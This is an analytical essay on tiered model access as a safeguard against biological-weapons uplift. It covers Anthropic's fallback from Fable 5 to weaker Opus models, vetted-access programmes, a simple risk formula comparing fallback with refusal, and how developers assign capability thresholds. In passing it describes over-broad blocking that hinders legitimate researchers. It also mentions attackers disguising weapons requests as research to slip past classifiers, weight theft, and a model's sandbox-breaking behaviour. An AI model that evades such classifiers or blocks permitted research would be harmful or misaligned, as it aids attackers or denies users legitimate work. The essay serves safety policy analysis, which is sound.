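# Tiered model access as a biological safeguard: do weaker models limit uplift, and who decides which model counts as weaker?

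## What tiered access and biological uplift mean

Tiered model access means offering AI models at several levels of capability or permission (model tiers) and deciding, by topic or customer, who gets which level. In biology, developers use it to stop their most capable models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, while keeping those models available for nearly everything else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about how its version works. OpenAI also has such programmes, and Google DeepMind has announced plans for one.

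If someone asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, a question about virology, an automated check will probably block it. The application then runs the question on a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model wrote the answer. Opus stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked message pauses the conversation.

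Anthropic uses the term "fallback" for passing a stopped request to a weaker model, the fallback model, instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 launched, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. By August, Opus 5 had replaced it for biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also lists Opus 5 as the biology fallback for the newer Fable 5.2.

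Accounts differ on how weak the weaker model is. At the launch, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) said that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) made a more modest claim about Opus 5, that it has less biological capability than Fable 5 and can't give a malicious user as much assistance. Unless the fallback model can't help at all, someone has to find out how much less it helps, and for whom.

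### Four arrangements that people confuse

The most common tiers are commercial. Developers sell smaller, cheaper models alongside a flagship, and customers choose by task and budget. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday coding and knowledge work, and its Fable and Mythos models for harder technical work. These tiers are a poor guide to biological risk. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a protein-design test on which Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, higher than Mythos 5.1 at 79.1%, although Anthropic reserves the Mythos line for vetted organisations. Mythos 5.2 scored highest, at 85.1%. This is only one test, and designing proteins is very different from making a weapon, but it shows that a model's commercial tier doesn't determine its biological capability.

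Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations with the same underlying weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos has the relevant ones lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current pair the same way and gives both the same price. What users can do with Mythos also depends on which safeguards are lifted for them. In its launch post, Anthropic said that its cybersecurity partners would get the model with the cyber safeguards lifted, while its planned biology programme would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones.

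That arrangement doesn't involve a weaker model and would work just as well if Fable refused every blocked request outright. Fallback adds the weaker model, mostly for usefulness. Anthropic argued in the launch post that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable. For preventing biological weapons alone, a refusal would be at least as safe, unless it drove people to a less careful product. To be useful to everyone else who asks, fallback also gives malicious users whatever help Opus 5 can provide with a blocked request. Anthropic also runs a fallback on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which sends some blocked requests to an even less capable model.

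Under vetted access, the developer checks an organisation's or a person's identity and purpose, then removes some restrictions for them. Anthropic and OpenAI usually call this "trusted access". In August 2026 Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, and had only begun to enrol participants in a Mythos programme that it was setting up with the US government. By November life scientists could apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. That programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, so vetted users don't always get the strongest model.

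OpenAI instead offers its most capable biology model as a separate product, GPT-Rosalind, built for research in biology, drug discovery and translational medicine. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* announced it in April 2026, and since September eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get it through a trusted-access programme. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another programme, which lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biological work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. Because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, someone who gets past the safeguards on Fable has reached the full biological ability of Mythos. Getting past the safeguards on a mainline OpenAI model doesn't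 give access to GPT-Rosalind, though the mainline model may be capable enough to worry about.

Google DeepMind intends to offer a counterpart but has not yet done so. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported in November that the company would look to give the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its frontier Gemini models and its specialised science models.

### Biological uplift

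Biological uplift is the help a model gives someone towards a biological weapon beyond what they could get from other sources. A model that recites a textbook passage gives no uplift to a reader who could have opened the textbook. Without the comparison to other sources, a developer could not tell an answer that is merely alarming from one that changes what somebody can do.

One can define uplift as a person's chance of succeeding with the model and everything else they have, minus their chance of succeeding with everything else alone. Suppose 30 in 100 people complete a task with the model and 25 in 100 complete it with a search engine. The uplift on that task is five percentage points, even if the model's answers look expert. A model's score on a biology exam therefore doesn't measure uplift, because the exam includes no comparison group working without the model.

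The answer also depends on which "other sources" one counts. In June, Anthropic gave internet search engines as its example. Zhang and colleagues, in a February 2026 paper quoted by Hindustan Times, asked whether language models let novices perform better than they would with internet-only resources. In August, Anthropic used a broader phrase, saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else. "Anywhere else" is a demanding standard because it includes every rival model. A model could give real uplift over a search engine but none over an equally capable free model, and its uplift could shrink over time even if the model did not change.

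Tiered access involves two separate amounts of uplift, one from the strong model and one from the fallback model. If Opus 5 gives someone most of the uplift that Fable 5 would have given, moving them to Opus 5 achieves little. Both amounts vary with what the person already knows.

### The novice and the well-resourced team

Discussions of biological risk tend to conflate two kinds of actor. One is a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a weapon that already exists. The knowledge is available, but the novice lacks the skill to find, understand and act on it. CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for models that could meaningfully help such a person. The other is a well-resourced team, possibly working for a state, that wants to make a novel weapon. It already has trained people, equipment and money, but may lack a few kinds of rare expertise. CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for models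 that could substitute for that expertise.

In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for previous models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Evidently, a model that does not cross CB-2 can still considerably help the threat actors CB-2 is concerned with.

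A weaker fallback model may limit the sophisticated team more than the novice. A known weapon doesn't get harder to make as AI improves, so the competence a novice needs from a model stays roughly the same, while each new generation of fallback models is more competent than the last. At some point the fallback model may know enough to help the novice. A team trying to make something novel needs help at the limit of what any model can do, and a model one step behind may be unable to provide it.

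However, a novice whose request falls back to Opus 5 still faces safeguards, because Anthropic has deployed narrower blocks on harmful chemical and biological uses with all its recent frontier models. The team is also better at avoiding the fallback. Anthropic observes that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and if the check misses the request, Fable answers it at full ability.

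Anthropic introduced the broad biology fallback partly out of concern about well-resourced malicious actors. It explained at the launch that it had long blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons and was no longer certain that this was enough. It also cited the growing ability of models to do real scientific work. In its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, the US Intelligence Community judged that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. "Could support" doesn't prove that anyone intended a weapon, but these users were scientists, so a safeguard designed only to stop untrained people would not have targeted them.

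### Dual-use requests, classifiers and false positives

This is hard because much of biology is dual-use. A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve either medicine or a weapon, and Anthropic gives two examples from ordinary medical research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An observer who didn't know who these scientists were would have seen people growing a pathogen and purifying a poison, and the wording of a request likewise doesn't reliably show its purpose.

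Anthropic nonetheless has to sort requests very quickly by their words, and it uses safety classifiers to do so. These are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those in a restricted area. To train a classifier, Anthropic writes rules that separate restricted from permitted content and produces training examples from them. The trained classifier can still block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a restricted one through (a false negative).

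Anthropic chose to accept many false positives when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology questions, including a wide safety margin of questions that were very likely harmless, because a single catastrophic misuse would outweigh a great deal of annoyance. In August it changed which questions it blocked, and biology fallbacks in its tests fell by about 85%. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

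Anthropic defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside the restricted area, and it places dual-use research inside that area. If a vaccine researcher asks an innocent question about virology and the classifier blocks it, the researcher gets an answer from Opus 5 instead. The block doesn't count as a false positive, because the classifier did what Anthropic trained it to do. A better classifier wouldn't help this researcher much, because the question doesn't show who is asking. Vetted access supplies that information.

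### From staged release to structured access

All of these safeguards run on computers that the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so people can run it themselves without the classifier, the fallback or the identity check.

Developers were arguing about this well before biology became the main worry. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of internet text. OpenAI withheld the trained model for fear of malicious uses and published a much smaller one instead, followed in steps by larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) described this "staged release" as a way to gain time between releases to weigh the risks and benefits of larger models. According to *How to Share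 Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model, and two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated it that August. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already out, and later that year it published the largest one, including the weights, as a test case for developers of future powerful models. Staged release therefore still ended with a model that anyone could download. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers instead let people use a model at arm's length, restrict what they can do with it, and prevent them from modifying it to undo the restrictions. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane contrasted this with open-sourcing, where anyone may download a copy. Today's vetted access is also structured access, since a laboratory that qualifies for Mythos gets looser safeguards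 but still sends its questions to a model that Anthropic controls.

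## The argument that a weaker model lowers the risk, and what it assumes

Anthropic's case for fallback comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Without its biology safeguards, Fable 5 would give a malicious user help that they couldn't find anywhere else.
2. The safety classifier catches most of the requests through which they would get that help.
3. The fallback model, in Anthropic's words, "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user".
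4. The user can't make up the difference from some other source.
5. So passing their requests to the fallback model lowers their chance of building a weapon.

The conclusion compares fallback only with letting Fable 5 answer everything. Anthropic makes the same comparison in its June system card, where it judges that the new safeguards significantly reduce the risk from novel weapons relative to releasing Fable 5 without them. The malicious user's chance of success could still be higher than if Fable 5 had refused to answer, or if Anthropic had never released the model.

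### A simple model

Let T be an attacker's chance of success with the top model, W their chance with the fallback model, and S their chance with the best outside source, such as a search engine or another company's model. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches. For simplicity, suppose the classifier catches either all of an attacker's requests or none, so r is also the chance of catching any one attacker.

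Without safeguards, attackers succeed with chance T. Under fallback, the attackers whom the classifier misses still have T. Those it catches use the fallback model or the outside source, whichever is better, so their chance is max(W, S), the larger of the two. The average over both groups is (1 − r) × T + r × max(W, S). Subtracting that from T gives the risk that fallback removes:

r × (T − max(W, S))

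Refusal leaves a caught attacker with the outside source alone, so it removes:

r × (T − S)

At the same r, refusal removes at least as much as fallback, because max(W, S) is never smaller than S.

Suppose T = 12%, W = 7% and S = 5%, which are illustrative numbers and not estimates of any real risk. If a broad classifier with fallback catches 95% of harmful requests, it removes 0.95 × (12 − 7) = 4.75 percentage points of risk. If a narrow classifier with refusal catches 60%, it removes 0.6 × (12 − 5) = 4.2 points. Fallback removes slightly more risk in this example, even though refusing any given request is safer than passing it to the weaker model.

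Tiered access does better than outright refusal because its false positives do less harm, so its classifier can be broader. A classifier that catches more harmful requests usually stops more harmless ones too. If every false positive left a nurse or a student with no answer, the developer would be under pressure to narrow the classifier. If they get an answer from Opus 5 instead, the developer can leave it broad. Anthropic has roughly followed this pattern, moving from narrow blocks to broad ones only when it had a fallback model to answer the blocked requests. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

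The result is sensitive to the numbers, as a few variations show.

| Illustrative case | T | W | S | Points removed: broad classifier with fallback (r = 0.95) | Points removed: narrow classifier with refusal (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 12% | 7% | 5% | 4.75 | 4.2 |
| A better outside source appears | 12% | 7% | 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| The fallback model improves | 12% | 9% | 5% | 2.85 | 4.2 |
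| Refused users can still open the weaker model | 12% | 7% | 5% | 4.75 | 3.0 |

When the outside source improves to 10%, fallback loses 60% of its benefit, even though the developer's models and classifier haven't changed. The fallback model's weakness also stops mattering, because a caught attacker would use the outside source instead.

Refusal becomes the better option than fallback if the fallback model improves enough to push W past about 7.6%, only slightly above the starting figure. The same happens if the narrow classifier catches more than about 68% of harmful requests, and there is some reason to think it could. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how models handle risky and harmless biology questions. The overly cautious models mostly refused questions closely related to dangerous knowledge, and SecureBio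 concluded that a better definition of the line would probably help. Anthropic's August update also suggests that a narrower classifier could work. The update removed most biology fallbacks, and Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use requests, so much of the original breadth may have been adding little to r. But refusing dual-use requests would hinder researchers a lot, however precisely the line was drawn.

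The last row of the table seems to me the most important for Anthropic's situation. The formula for refusal holds only if the refused user can't ask the weaker model instead, but Anthropic offers its Opus models to the public. In its Messages API, which developers use to build on Claude, Anthropic blocks a stopped request by default and lets developers resend it to an Opus model. Anyone refused by Fable can still end up with W. To get the full benefit of refusal, Anthropic would have to make Opus refuse the same requests, which would have far greater downsides than changing how Fable behaves.

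A developer can also avoid refusing without using a weaker model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that a choice between full compliance and refusal works poorly for dual-use biology, because a model can often answer such requests safely at a high level. It proposes training the model to judge the safety of its answer. The formula still applies, with W as the attacker's chance given only the high-level answer. But if the safeguard fails, a strong model trained to give only high-level answers still has the detailed knowledge, whereas Opus 5 can't supply knowledge it doesn't have.

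### What has to be true

**The top model has to be better at biology specifically.** A higher average score across coding, law and mathematics doesn't make T larger than W, and Opus 5.5 beat an earlier Mythos model at protein design. Anthropic now seems to choose the fallback model by subject. At the June launch, every blocked request went to the most recent Opus model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5.5 is available. Using an older model presumably keeps W lower than the June rule would have.

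The fallback model should contain little more knowledge than an attacker could find elsewhere, but it should also be as good as possible so that it is useful. Anthropic has described the fallback for Fable 5 and 5.1 as its "next-most-capable model", one that can respond to these types of queries. Each improvement that makes fallback less annoying for researchers may also raise W.

The size of the gap probably also depends on the task. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Most biology benchmarks test models one question at a time, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) argues that this likely underestimates how much a model helps over an extended interaction. If both claims are right, T − W could be larger for a months-long weapons project than benchmark scores suggest.

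OpenAI has more control over the gap, because it built a separate model for the purpose. Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* reported that GPT-Rosalind significantly outperforms OpenAI's publicly available models on chemistry and biology tasks and on experimental design. Google DeepMind's planned trusted access would need a similar gap, because reserving a Gemini model for vetted users does little for safety if the public one is as good at biology.

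**The weaker model has to be weaker at a step that stops attackers.** A modest improvement at a hard step can add as much risk as perfecting an easier one. Suppose a project needs a sound design and successful production, with illustrative chances of 50% and 10%, so the overall chance is 5%. A model that guarantees a sound design raises the overall chance to 10%. So does a model that gives no help with design but doubles the chance of successful production to 20%.

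If an attacker is certain to succeed at design with either the top model or the fallback model, and neither helps with production, the attacker does equally well with both, even if one writes much better designs. In Anthropic's June trial of catastrophic biological scenarios, non-expert teams reported the least help with acquisition and production. If most attackers fail at those steps, a large difference between two models at other steps is weak evidence about T − W.

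**No outside source can be as good.** OpenAI tested something close to this assumption in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It trained one of its own open-weight models to be as capable as possible at risky biology, then compared it with open-weight models that others had already released. It concluded that its model added minimal risk beyond theirs. In the formula's terms, T was close to S. A developer that finds this has a good case for releasing the model rather than restricting it. Anthropic claims the opposite about Fable 5, and that claim needs rechecking whenever another company releases a strong model.

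**The fallback model needs safeguards of its own.** Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers that can block requests on the fallback model too. Suppose that, in the starting example, these classifiers stop half of the harmful requests that reach Opus 5 and leave those attackers with the outside source. A caught attacker's average chance of success then drops from 7% to 6%, and fallback removes 5.7 percentage points instead of 4.75.

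The estimate of half may be optimistic for well-resourced attackers, because those of their requests that the broad classifier sends to Opus are subject to the kind of narrow blocks that Anthropic had already come to doubt.

Safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the biology classifiers didn't run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. That means r was zero for that traffic, regardless of how the classifiers performed in tests. It isn't evidence that attackers got help, because contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public.

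**The argument assumes that the attacker has to go through the classifier.** Anthropic thinks that a determined, highly sophisticated state actor could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't currently believe that such actors are prioritising this. If an attacker did steal the weights, r would be zero and the choice between fallback and refusal would make no difference.

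**The argument assumes that several models together can't be much better than the best one alone.** If a user can gain by combining models, fallback removes less risk than the formula gives. Anthropic retains Fable traffic for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread across many requests.

### Whether the weaker model is already too dangerous

Some people would reject fallback because W is already too high, and there is decent evidence for this. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, when it was the fallback model, scored 0.47 on a virology test, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic had also put many earlier models in the same CB-1 class as Mythos 5, so a developer may not rule out that a model could help novices even when it is a step behind the best. On this view, passing a weapons request from Fable to Opus only slightly reduces the expertise available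 to the user.

The reply is that the argument for fallback doesn't require W to be safe. In the starting example, an attacker whom the classifier catches has a 7% chance of succeeding instead of 5%, which is bad but better than 12%. If those two extra percentage points are unacceptable, the developer should strengthen the blocks on Opus. Letting Fable answer would raise the risk further, and having Fable refuse would do little while anyone can use Opus.

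This reply works better for some requests than for others. No legitimate user needs an answer to a clearly harmful request, so both models should refuse it, and Anthropic uses narrow blocks to try to ensure this. Dual-use requests are harder, because Opus answers them for the sake of people who have a good reason to ask. Those answers may be all that a novice needs, but a team working on a novel weapon may run into the limits of even the top model. Anthropic's testers found Mythos 5 weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering when they pointed out its errors, and an Opus model is unlikely to be much better at either.

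I think this objection is serious for known weapons and weaker for novel ones, though it gets stronger each time a developer upgrades its fallback model.

### Whether skill and materials are the real limit

The opposite objection is that the models hardly matter because attackers fail for other reasons. It rests on a point that Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads AI and biotechnology research at RAND, a policy research organisation, makes in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). She says that getting information out of a model is one small step, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

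Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally gain through years at the bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", which shows up only when someone carries out the work. Most earlier studies tested whether a model helped people describe an attack or write a protocol. Executing a design is much harder than describing it, especially for people without relevant expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a lack of hands-on skill remains a significant barrier for non-experts, and that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could do with the internet alone.

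If this is right, T, W and S are all small and nearly equal, so both formulas give results close to zero, but the burden on researchers remains. Anthropic acknowledged in August that, because of its safeguards, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist working on a vaccine describes asking several models for help with a computational step. ChatGPT and Claude restricted what they would provide, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, helped substantially more. This is a single account by the person affected, but it is the result we would expect if the objection is right.

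One reply is that models can supply some of the missing skill. A novice whose experiment fails can ask a model what went wrong, which a textbook doesn't allow. Anthropic makes this contrast with the internet, which is full of contradictory information and can't help in real time when someone gets stuck. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether models could find and correct deliberate errors in laboratory protocols, and found them rapidly approaching expert level. It concluded that people with limited laboratory experience might manage procedures that would otherwise take extensive training. I think that conclusion goes further than the test supports, because the errors were in written text, and a person at a bench first has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it correctly. Still, the 2026 review also cites an analysis arguing that people overstate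 the tacit-knowledge barrier, so researchers haven't settled the question.

Another reply is that some potential attackers already have the skill. The users in all five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September were scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*), who don't need to be taught how to work in a laboratory. They might lack time or expertise in a neighbouring field, and models are good at making up for both. Materials are a harder limit to overcome than lack of skill, because a model's answers can't supply them. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by someone who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, holds that AI tools already let moderately skilled people do some design work better than experts. It also holds that nobody could manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

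Model safeguards still reduce risk when there are barriers elsewhere. Suppose tighter control of materials halves every attacker's chance, whatever model they use. The starting example becomes T = 6%, W = 3.5% and S = 2.5%, and fallback removes 2.375 points instead of 4.75. The absolute benefit is halved, but it is still about 40% of the attacker's chance. The model would make no difference only if the control of materials stopped everyone. Guerra doesn't conclude that developers should drop their restrictions. RAND's strategy is to put obstacles along the whole pathway to an attack, combining managed access to models with screening of gene-synthesis orders, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace it.

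Neither formula includes the burden on researchers. To weigh that burden against the points removed, one would need to know how many people are trying to build such weapons, how much harm a success would do, and whether a model changes the number who try. Guerra lists the last of these among the things that are difficult to assess. Anthropic's view is that avoiding a catastrophe is worth a great deal of inconvenience, and I find that persuasive where the top model offers something that other sources don't. But the vaccine researcher got the help from DeepSeek, and an attacker could have done the same, so the restriction delayed the researcher without making anyone safer.

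## How developers assign models to capability classes

Anthropic lets Opus 5 answer many biology questions that it stops Fable 5 from answering, because it judged Opus 5 less capable of helping with novel weapons. This kind of judgment assigns a model to a capability class, the risk category that determines its safeguards in one domain. Developers define these classes themselves, run most of the tests and make the final decision.

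### The thresholds

Anthropic defines its capability classes in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes how it handles catastrophic risks. A model reaches the CB-1 class if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The definition covers the whole path to an attack, so great skill at one step matters only if that step was holding the person back.

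A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical team that has plenty of resources but lacks a world-leading specialist. The model has crossed CB-2 if the team could use it to complete the whole process, from design through dissemination, without recruiting one of the few such specialists it would otherwise need.

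CB-1 therefore concerns how much a model helps, whereas CB-2 requires that it replace a specialist. A model could double an expert team's chance of success and still fall short of CB-2 if the team still needed the specialist.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model is High if it can meaningfully help novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known threats. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it could engineer or synthesise a dangerous agent from start to finish without human intervention. CB-2 has no equivalent criterion for automation.

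High roughly corresponds to CB-1, but OpenAI measures a model's help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model can't drop out of High just because free models have caught up with it. But the class is a poor guide to how much risk a safeguard removes today, when outside sources may be far better than they were in 2021.

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without mitigation. The level that covers biology is CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift 1. Under the September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches this level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so a small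 increase in the chance of a very large attack could count. The 2024 version had separate levels for amateurs and experts. With a single level, Google has no formal way to classify a model as dangerous in a novice's hands but not yet in an expert team's, a distinction on which Anthropic has based most of its recent decisions.

### From testing to safeguards

Anthropic starts testing a model before it is finished, using several snapshots, or copies saved at different points in training. One version is "helpful-only", with the safeguards removed, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest score any snapshot reached on each test, to estimate the most the model could do.

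Automated tests are the easiest evidence to gather. Anthropic also uses red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people with a task. It may skip both for a model that is no more capable than the company's best existing model. The reasoning is that if model A is below a threshold and model B is no more capable than A, then B is below it too. This is sound as long as B is no more capable than A in every ability that matters to the threshold. If each model is better at different abilities, someone has to decide which ones count for more.

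According to Anthropic (2026), its subject-matter experts write up their findings and get internal feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision. Anthropic publishes the reasoning in a system card when it releases the model. It also publishes periodic Risk Reports covering all its models.

A CB-1 determination triggers safeguards at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include real-time safety classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. ASL-3 also covers threat intelligence, rapid responses to newly discovered bypasses, and security against theft of the model's weights.

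Anthropic places the burden of proof differently for its two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. It says it's hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, and it puts recent models in that class unless there is compelling evidence against doing so. It puts a model in CB-2 only when it finds enough evidence that the model can replace rare experts.

OpenAI's procedure under the 2025 framework is similar. It runs automated tests, investigates further where needed, and passes the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leadership for a decision. A High model must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model must also have them during development. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an "alert threshold" set below the critical capability level, so it has time to respond before a model reaches that level.

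### How Anthropic's models came to have different safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together with different biology safeguards. It couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of uplift that called for ASL-3 protections, so it deployed the model with them. It released Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 standard, partly because of a trial in which Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 did.

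Sonnet 4.5 got ASL-3 protections in September 2025, only four months after Opus 4. The smaller Haiku 4.5 was released in October under ASL-2. By 2026 Anthropic was also treating Sonnet 4.6 as CB-1, as a precaution. CB-1 therefore no longer separates Anthropic's strongest model from the one below it, and it can't explain why Fable should pass a biology question to Opus. The reason has to be a difference between models that are all above CB-1 and below CB-2.

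| Model | Release | Anthropic's judgment | Biology safeguards for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Couldn't rule out uplift requiring ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 not required | ASL-2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 applied | ASL-3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-3 not required | ASL-2 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | ASL-3 plus broad biology restrictions on Fable |
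| Opus 5 | July 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | ASL-3, at the same level as Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Same as Fable 5 |

#### Mythos 5

Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was near the border of CB-2. The strongest evidence that it had crossed came from an exercise in which biologists without specialist knowledge of the task did better overall than specialists, when both groups used the model. Several red-teamers independently reported that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Anthropic believed the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

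Two weaknesses counted most in the other direction. Mythos 5 combined and extended published knowledge well but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgment. It carried out plans in which it had found flaws, and it missed how small errors add up over a long project. Anthropic added that models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science from them still takes a lot of expertise.

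Anthropic also couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Reviewers may overrate or underrate a design that hasn't been tested, so this uncertainty doesn't clearly favour either answer.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but gave Fable 5 broader biology restrictions than its class required, because the model could still help expert teams. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that sent users to Opus "sometimes comically" broad.

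#### Opus 5

About six weeks later, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 5 needed the same restrictions. Its automated tests gave little reason to treat the model differently. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 in biology, and slightly better on some tests. The two models were statistically indistinguishable on Anthropic's general capability index.

Anthropic nonetheless judged Opus 5 to be weaker at the long, open-ended research that a novel weapon would require. Its main example is a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and run a protein-design project on its own. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one.

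Mythos 5 had one attempt and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two attempts at different effort settings and got stuck checking its own work in both. In one, it stopped trying to distinguish the two muscle proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered no designs and produced no output for the last eight hours.

This is a big difference in outcome, but there were only three runs, and the Opus 5 snapshot wasn't the finished model. A separate test provides some evidence for the same conclusion. Each model received graded reports from earlier attempts at an RNA-design problem and tried to improve on them. Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on every measure but one. This suggests that Opus 5 really is weaker at learning from earlier work, but by much less than the protein project suggested.

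How much this weakness would protect anyone depends on whether an attacker could correct it. The models worked alone in the experiment, but a team of scientists could supervise them and stop a model that spent hours on unnecessary checks. In Anthropic's defence, CB-2 is about replacing scarce judgment, and a model that needs an expert to notice its mistakes hasn't replaced the expert. But a supervised model could still help the team a lot, and Anthropic had restricted Fable 5 because of that kind of help.

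The more serious problem is how Anthropic decided what evidence to collect. It limited the Opus 5 evaluation to automated tests, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials, because the model didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos 5. Yet the automated tests didn't show that Opus 5 was weaker overall. Anthropic's conclusion that it was weaker relied heavily on the three runs of the small protein experiment, which therefore helped justify skipping the human studies that could have checked their results.

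In cybersecurity, Anthropic found Opus 5 substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws but still gave it nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. In biology, where the automated scores were about equal, it gave Opus 5 the looser safeguards of Opus 4.8. A reader who saw only the test scores would have expected the opposite, but Anthropic may well have been right to weigh the evidence differently in the two domains.

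Other models also get their class mainly by comparison. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, didn't advance the company's frontier beyond the Opus and Mythos models, and made a similar finding about Opus 4.8. These cases are easier than Opus 5. If the comparison is clear, repeating every human trial would mostly use up experts' time.
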